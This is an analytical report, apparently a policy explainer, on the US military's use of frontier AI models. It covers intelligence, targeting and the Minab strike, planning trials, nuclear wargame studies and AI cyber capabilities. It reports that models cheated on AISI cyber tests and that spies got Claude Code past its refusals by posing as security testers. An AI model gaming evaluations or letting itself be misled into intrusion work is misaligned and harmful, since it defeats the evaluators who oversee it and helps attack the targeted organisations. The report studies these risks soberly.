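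Officials indicated in December that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out, and the other two arrived on 31 August, almost nine months after the launch. Vincent reports that both had cleared Impact Level 5, as Gemini had. This falls well short of the January strategy, in which Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil to offer leading models at all classification levels. The delay suggests that a product can need a lot of work between its announcement and its release to users, though it does not prove that the Pentagon missed its 30-day target, which concerns new models from its suppliers.

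The military edition of ChatGPT offers chat, file handling, shared projects and customised assistants for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms. In September, a GenAI.mil user told Vincent that it had no API, the connection through which other programs send requests to a model, and that it could not work inside the user's inbox. The user also could not build agents with it, although the GenAI.mil task force had given sailors in Hawaii a course on building agents in July. Perhaps access varied between users, or the user and the task force meant different things by "agent".

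### What the developer can still see and change

A developer without access to a closed network may not know whether the military used its model in a particular attack. Biddle recounts that Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Amodei replied that he did not know.

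The developer has the most influence before delivery, when it trains the model and decides which requests the model should refuse. After delivery, engineers who work beside military users may learn a lot about how the model is used, but secrecy rules limit what they can tell colleagues who lack clearances.

Anthropic lost its challenge to its supply-chain risk designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government customers, after deployment. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

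The court was right that a developer can influence a model without a live connection to it, because a tendency that the developer trained into the model remains when the model is installed elsewhere. But this is true of every supplier that trains its own model, including those that replaced Anthropic, and it doesn't show that Anthropic had interfered or planned to. A customer can reduce the risk by testing each version before installing it and keeping the old one ready in case the new one behaves badly.

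A contract can give a developer more visibility into its model than the technology does. OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The papers that The Intercept received for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

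### Replacing Claude

Anthropic was the first developer of advanced AI to have its tools in agencies doing classified work. The government and military had used its tools since 2024, and by early 2026 the military was using Claude directly, within Maven, and in other companies' products.

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic and the government failed to agree on limits to military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's products over six months. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports the order and Hegseth's announcement that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the Pentagon had to replace Anthropic's model while using it in the war.

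Any replacement for Claude needed a contract, a suitable cloud and security approval, and then somebody had to connect it to the same data and tools. Two models can respond quite differently to the same instruction, so people using procedures built around Claude had reason to check them again with the new model. Users also had to learn the new model's weaknesses. A former senior defence official told the BBC that people inside the Pentagon were concerned about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other suppliers.

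On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, estimated that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used for the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems in early June. The six months ended in late August with the work unfinished.

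Michael told reporters on 10 September that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. He added that all the work in Maven had moved "months ago".

People familiar with the Pentagon's use of AI, however, told the BBC that Claude was still in use in the last week of September or shortly after, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Several described it as part of Maven. Michael was the responsible official, but he had an interest in showing that the change had gone smoothly. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have known only part of a large system. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had moved the main Maven functions while some units kept using Claude for others.

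On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk obtained the same statement for its article *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. The statement came 220 days after the order and more than five weeks past the deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took the delay as a sign that such models "are not just plug and play".

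Michael was more guarded on 20 November, when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied "Not for sort of war activities", and also excluded supply-chain activities and the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to the interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have been speaking loosely, but this answer is narrower than the October statement and leaves room for some other use. Going by the Pentagon's statements, the move away from Claude looks complete for military operations. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael had also ruled out Anthropic's return a month earlier.

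Contractors had to pay for the change too. Within days of the February order, an investor, Harstrick, said companies in his portfolio were already replacing Claude because they read the Pentagon's requirements strictly. Capital Brief quotes him and cites a Reuters report that Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, was also likely to remove Anthropic's technology. Neither the Pentagon nor these companies have given a total cost, so time is the best available measure of how hard the switch was.

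Michael concluded in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute. Its single supplier might also have fallen behind competitors. He said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, but he gave no test results. The Pentagon now wants several models available and an architecture that prevents "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier because leaving would cost too much.

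Hegseth had already ordered part of the remedy in a January memorandum, seven weeks before the break with Anthropic. He told programme managers to build systems from replaceable parts and to document the connections well enough for another company to fit a new part without the main contractor's help. The memorandum did not make systems already built around Claude easy to change.

Having several contracts helps the Pentagon only if another model is ready to take over. It would have to keep a second model approved, connected to the data and tested on the same work, and pay for it even when few people use it. It would also still depend on the platform the models run on. If the Pentagon quarrelled with Palantir, it could struggle to replace Maven even with eight AI suppliers under contract.

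## What do the models do in intelligence analysis, planning and logistics, and does it work?

Much of what frontier models do for the armed forces is staff work. Before a commander orders anything, people have to read incoming reports, work out what the force could do, and check that it has the fuel, parts and crews to do it. A general-purpose model can help because these jobs are largely reading, comparing and drafting. The model produces a summary, a set of options or a forecast, and a person decides what to do with it.

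### Summarising and cross-checking reports

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a building on an old target list still belongs to an enemy navy. She types the question into a platform such as Maven. Software searches the connected databases and passes the most relevant reports to the model. The model writes a summary, ideally with a reference for each claim, and points out where two reports disagree. The analyst opens the references, corrects the summary and sends it to an officer, who decides whether the building stays on the list.

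Errors can enter at every step. If a report sits in a database that nobody connected to the model, the model cannot use it, and the summary will read just as smoothly without it. A summary may also contain claims that appear in none of the reports, which engineers call hallucinations. References guard against these only if somebody opens them. Outdated data are harder to catch, because a summary can match its source perfectly when the source has been wrong for years. And an analyst who found the last fifty summaries accurate has little reason to check the next one closely. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this habit of deferring to a machine.

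Testers could measure these errors fairly easily by giving the same reports to analysts with and without a model, then counting what each group missed or invented. No such test of the models in Maven or GenAI.mil seems to be public. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data showing that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time, but identifying objects is a different task from summarising a report.

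### Official and unofficial accounts of the Iran war

American officials have openly discussed using AI against Iran, but mostly in general terms. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds. DefenseScoop also quotes him as saying that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". On 16 April he repeated that humans were always in the loop, as Lokmat Times (2026) reported from a Pentagon briefing.

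Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at a Palantir conference on 12 March that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). He said it also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

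Most of what is known about Claude's role in Maven comes from press reports. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Outsiders can't easily check these accounts, partly because Maven contains other software that might have produced a given recommendation.

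The official figures measure the pace of the strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 5,500 by 11 March. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after a month. He cites an Axios report that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Producing target lists faster could have helped the military do what its commanders asked without bringing them any closer to ending the war.

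### The school strike at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Other counts differ, and Iranian state media gave a higher one. Many people at first suspected that AI had picked the target.

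The underlying mistake was years old. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base, with separate entrances, and that by 2018 it had painted walls and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

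The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public knows of its findings only through officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They described a series of small failures. The site was entered into Maven with its old military label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, for reasons that remain unclear. Hegseth had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians by roughly 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

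Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven, but that users often understand a tool differently from what the contract says. Some people at Central Command were relying on the software to catch their mistakes. Such misunderstandings are a serious weakness in any arrangement that depends on people to catch the software's errors.

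In March, before these details emerged, former military officials and others blamed the people who gathered intelligence and built target lists (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They thought the compound had probably been on a target list for a long time. Their account is compatible with the later one. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it, while a rushed schedule and too much trust in software left fewer chances to notice the error. The reporting does not show an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school, as The New Indian Express points out in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. It is also unclear whether Claude, rather than another part of Maven, ever processed the Minab record.

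AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that a simple internet search could have found the school, and a language model with access to public sources can run such a search for every site on a list. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had missed or how many of its warnings were false. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features like this and so don't get them.

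In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. The state has a duty to verify targets, and it would not meet that duty by blaming the software or the people who maintained the database.

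Pentagon investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the findings had been delayed since then by the need to examine failures going back years. In October, however, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold them until after the midterms (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). O'Connor found that they were still unpublished on 26 November. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel their release.

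Minab is a single case, so it can't show whether AI raises or lowers the number of civilians killed overall. That would require comparing many strikes made with and without AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, though the AI it studied was older than today's frontier models.

### Drafting courses of action

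A course of action is a proposed plan for a mission that sets out which units will do what, with which weapons, by what route and when. Staff give a planning tool the objective, the available aircraft and weapons, the weather and the commander's guidance, and the tool drafts several courses of action. Staff discard the ones that won't work and present the rest to the commander, who picks one or asks for more. The tool may omit a factor that an experienced planner would consider, or assign an aircraft that broke down that morning. Under time pressure, staff may choose from the tool's options without checking for anything missing.

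The US Air Force tested such tools in 2025 in three trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. It reported that AI sped up planning sevenfold in the first trial, with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold.

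Some of those machine-made plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude described the mistakes as subtle ones, such as not allowing for the right sensor in particular weather. Such mistakes take more expertise and time to find than obvious ones, and the time spent checking should be added to the eight seconds. The software teams had only two weeks to build their tools, and the general expected later versions to make fewer errors.

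The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* pointed out that the U.S. Air Force's press release was much more enthusiastic. The release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says that the software was about as accurate as people. It also says that two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is far more than any staff could check. The tool achieved 70% valid recommendations, and the release says that one change to an algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

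In the third trial, the Air Force compared tools from six companies with American, Canadian and British personnel on a wider range of problems, such as protecting a disabled ship drifting at sea. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the human plans met that standard 48% of the time and typically took around 19 minutes to produce.

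These numbers overstate the AI tools' advantage for several reasons, most of which Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people tended to forget or misremember them, while the best tools did not. But the company behind the winning tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The trial also used unclassified approximations of real military data.

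The comparison is also uneven, because the 97% is for the best of six tools, picked after the results were in, while the 48% is for the human plans as a group. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. Better still, the Air Force could compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't, since it does not intend to let the software plan alone. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out. The Air Force did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the tools ran on a frontier developer's model.

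### Language models in simulated crises

In DASH, the decision to act had already been made, and the tools were used only to work out how to carry it out. A model that simulates battles, as Claude reportedly did for Central Command, may also influence whether a commander thinks an attack is wise. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in invented crises.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was worded. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

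Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in two-sided games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options were described in words, without numbers to show which were more extreme. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one and told only the side whose choice had been replaced.

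At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulated accidents pushed its already extreme choices to the top of the scale, and Claude never reached it. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

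GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when the scenario had a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but when there was one, it used them in every game and won 75%. A staff officer who had tested it only in scenarios without a deadline would misjudge how it behaves when time is short, as it often is in war.

Several limitations make these results unreliable as a forecast. Each model took only 14 places across the tournament, counting both sides when it played itself, so each place accounts for about seven percentage points of its results. No humans played the same scenarios, so it is unknown how often people would have used the weapons in a game where nobody dies. Every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat the crisis as a contest. Scenarios with different deadlines also had different stories,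 and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

A model also behaves differently when it plays a president than when a planner asks it for options. But the missing concessions could matter in planning too. If a model tends to leave compromise off its list of options, the officer reading the list sees several reasonable choices and no obvious error. Planners could test for this by giving a model past crises that ended in compromise and checking whether it proposes one. Researchers are widening the range of tests, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

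### Forecasting supply and maintenance

A logistics planner might want to know which of a brigade's trucks will probably break down in the next two months. Software gathers maintenance logs, mileage, parts stocks and delivery times. An ordinary statistical program can estimate failure rates from the numbers, while a language model reads the mechanics' notes, runs the program and explains the result. The planner then decides whether to order parts, take them from another unit or leave some trucks behind.

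If a unit records its repairs late, the forecast relies on outdated data. The model may also misread a note, invent a part number, or guess at a figure instead of running the program. A planner who trusts a neat-looking forecast may take parts from a unit that soon needs them. Yet these forecasts are easier to check than intelligence summaries, because planners can see two months later which trucks broke down. The Pentagon named logistics as one of its interests in frontier models in 2025, but there seem to be no public results comparing these models' forecasts with actual breakdowns, and there is less evidence for logistics than for intelligence or planning.

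Another risk is that a model working correctly can combine logistics records to reveal sensitive information that no single record contains. Garrett Lee, who sells security products to government for the technology company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example, reported by MeriTalk. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness data and deployment plans, all properly protected. Someone asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems over the next 60 days. The system combines the four sources and lists which units are likely to be weakest and when. An enemy would value that list more than any of the original documents.

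Checking each user's permissions doesn't solve this, because the person asking may have every right to see all four sources. The answer itself needs protection, but nobody has classified it because the model has only just written it. Intelligence officers have always pieced together secrets from harmless information, but it took them days and some skill, and a clerk with a chatbot can now do it by accident. An organisation could have software label answers according to what they reveal, keep a record of questions, or require an officer's approval before certain forecasts leave the system. Each of these measures has drawbacks. If every readiness forecast became secret, for example, the mechanics who could act on it might not be allowed to read it.

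### Claims of time saved

Most of the evidence the Pentagon offers for the everyday value of these tools is time saved. According to MeriTalk, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told a conference on 6 November that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. He said another agent, made for the White House's football World Cup task force, had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

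Savings on this scale are plausible, since staff spend a lot of time copying information from one form to another. But Hetrick's team built the agents, and he gave no error rates for either. It is unclear whether the 15 hours include time spent checking the agent's work, or how many times anyone measured the old and new processes. There was no comparison group, such as a similar unit that had reorganised the same work without AI. The team had sat with the soldiers in a tent at Fort Campbell and studied how they worked, which can save hours by itself. Getting a report on an unfolding emergency in 90 seconds is a real advantage, but it is dangerous if the report gives the wrong location.

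At the same conference, an Army technology specialist described Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. It draws on a curated set of approved Army documents, which makes it less likely to invent answers and makes its mistakes easier to trace. He gave no figures for its accuracy either, though a recruiting office could measure it with little effort by checking a few hundred answers against the rulebook.

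The anonymous official who told Vincent that GenAI.mil lacked links to email and other programs also said that, using Claude on a home computer, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and the work was presumably unclassified and suited to the tool. The official blamed the missing links more than the models. If that is right, the Pentagon could recover much of the lost time without a better model. But some of the links are missing for security reasons, because an agent that can read and answer an officer's email can also leak it.

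## What changed when models could find and exploit software flaws?

A model that finds software flaws can use the same skill to help someone defend a network or break into it, whereas a model that summarises reports mostly helps the people who use it.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program, or in how someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read private files or take control of the machine. Attackers and defenders both need to know where the flaw is and what triggers it. The attacker then writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, while the defender writes a patch to remove it and has to get the patch installed on every affected machine. Defenders often write exploits too, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real and shows how urgent it is.

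A developer can't easily train a model to help only defenders. It can teach the model to refuse requests that look like attacks, but a program's maintainer and a foreign spy may both ask the model to check the same code for flaws.

### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

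Each exercise tests only a few skills, whereas a real attack involves many steps across several machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

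AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. GPT-5.5 had finished in two of ten in an earlier AISI test, according to The Decoder. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference between these scores. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. No model had previously finished this simulated attack on an industrial control system.

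The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, and AISI pointed out that a notable jump in ability doesn't always come with a new release. A government that tests one version before launch could therefore miss an improvement made a few weeks later.

AISI also estimates how quickly these abilities are growing, by measuring the length of cyber task, in human experts' time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, task length would grow nearly threefold at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of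 a faster trend.

These doubling times are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure its limit. To keep results comparable over time, AISI also restricts how much text a model can process on each task, which understates what newer models can do. But the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model.

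### Defenders are missing from the tests

AISI's simulated networks have no security staff watching for intruders and lack many of the defensive tools a real company would use. The tests also don't penalise a model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI planned new tests with active defences, but its blog had listed no results from them by 25 November.

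Models also sometimes cheat. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model may therefore complete a task by getting around the test rather than by carrying out the attack, so evaluators have to read the records of what it did as well as count completed tasks.

The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. Astra was hardly any better than Sol at avoiding detection, succeeding 52% of the time in separate tests, compared with 51% for Sol.

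Irregular reported that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and is less independent than a government institute. OpenAI still rated the model Critical, a level it defines partly by the ability to attack many hardened systems. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have given weight to other evidence.

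### Flaws found in real software

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security, for 27 years. Anthropic withheld details of most of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet, so outsiders could check those only as maintainers fixed them.

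Irregular's account of Astra describes fewer flaws in more detail. The model found several zero-days, which are flaws that the people responsible for the software do not yet know about. One was in a widely used open-source database and let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in the engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains malicious code. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

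These discoveries are better evidence of practical ability than a score on a simulated network, because the software is in use. A raw count of flaws can still mislead, since many may be hard to reach or blocked by another defence. Counting only the flaws an attacker could use would be more informative but take far more work.

### Espionage and government use

In November 2025, months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people intervened at only a few important decisions in each campaign. The operators got the model to comply partly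 by pretending to work for a security firm testing a client's defences.

The model's output also included passwords that did not work and public information presented as secret, so the spies had to check it. They relied mostly on widely available hacking tools rather than new flaws the model had found. The model mainly saved labour, letting a few people run operations that would otherwise have needed a larger team. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details they needed to check its account. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of how the spies used its product, and it gives little idea of how often similar campaigns go unnoticed.

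Much less is known about what Western governments do with these models. Axios reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon, its parent department, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This alone doesn't show whether the agency uses the model for defence or attack. Even less is public about any use of them by US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's operations on computer networks.

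Civilian defenders have been more open. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). AISI used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own cloud systems, which it described in July in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. An organisation checking its own systems knows its network and can give the model full access, so the search is much easier than it would be for an intruder.

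### Can patching keep pace?

After someone finds a flaw, someone else has to confirm it, tell the software's maintainers, and wait while they write and test a patch. Every organisation that uses the software then has to notice the patch, check that it won't break anything important, and install it. A model can greatly speed up the search for flaws, but faster searching doesn't help organisations such as hospitals install patches any faster.

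Cybersecurity Dive reports that in March the security company Mandiant found patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits. With that delay, even an organisation that installs every patch immediately will be too late. Defenders can close the gap only by finding flaws earlier, which is where the new models could help them most.

Two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind up to 70% of websites, show how quickly attackers react when a flaw becomes public. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that PHP's maintainers warned on 20 October 2026 that a patch was coming and released it the next day. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to use the flaws in the hours before the public announcement, tens of thousands within 45 minutes of it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and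 eventually millions.

As of 23 October, however, the security company CrowdStrike had seen no successful attacks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. Attackers had to adapt their code to each target's version of PHP and its other software, which slowed them down. This may slow attackers less as models improve, because models do this sort of work well.

### CISA's three-day deadline

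On 10 June, CISA issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive that is the main American rule on how fast civilian agencies must patch. The directive bases the deadline on whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they could automate the whole attack, and whether the attack would give them partial or total control.

The patching deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, though some minor flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. For the most urgent flaws, agencies must also check the machine for signs that an intruder got in before the patch. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes guidance under which staff should identify urgent cases within two hours, apply critical patches within a day and finish a report within three days.

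Letting minor flaws wait is sensible when models are finding more than anyone can fix, but attackers can combine several flaws that would each do limited damage alone. In early October an intruder used three to take over a fully patched Ivanti remote-access device. SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list* notes that one of the three still had no patch in mid-October. If models make such combinations easier to find, a flaw that an agency has safely put off may become urgent with little warning. Deadlines under the directive can change in response, but only if someone notices that the flaw has become urgent.

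The three-day limit is also less strict than it sounds. CISA added the PHP flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October to fix them. That was eight days after the patch came out, although CISA had urged everyone to install it immediately.

CISA also has no legal power to enforce its directives, according to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* reports that 88 of 102 civilian agencies missed a June 2025 deadline for cloud security safeguards set by an earlier directive. That is a poor record for an order that agencies are legally required to follow. Securing cloud accounts is a different task from installing an urgent patch, though, so the share that misses the new deadlines may be different.

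The directive does not cover national security systems, and it applies to contractors only through their contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, has told suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. For military and intelligence systems, Executive Order 14409 gave the Pentagon and the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to prioritise cyber defence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). How quickly those systems now receive patches is not public.

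### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 had called for. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA, the Pentagon and private companies, and participation is voluntary for anyone outside government. An official told reporters that it would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. At the time, another part of the government was removing Anthropic's products from its networks.

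If a bank's model finds a flaw in a program that thousands of other companies use, the bank can report it through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle's software helps check that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. Human analysts then decide whether to contact the maintainers and coordinate a repair. Sorting reports this way could help volunteers who maintain open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* notes that many of them are struggling with the surge of AI-discovered bugs.

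Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has long worked on how researchers disclose flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that a well-run clearinghouse would have "real value". But she said the institute's coordination centre did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a database of unpatched flaws would be an obvious target. Anyone who broke into it could learn about weaknesses in many organisations at once.

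Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, a firm that sells security for AI-written code, thought the government had no need to step in because private companies were already doing the work well. He added that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, and that the administration would do better to restore the agency's staff and partnerships. Stamos has some commercial interest in leaving the field to industry, but his point about CISA is fair, because the Treasury has little experience working with the researchers and maintainers such a scheme depends on.

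Companies may also hesitate to report flaws in their own systems. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a lawyer's warning that doing so could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, the main legal protections for sharing such information were due to expire on 30 September, less than three months after the launch.

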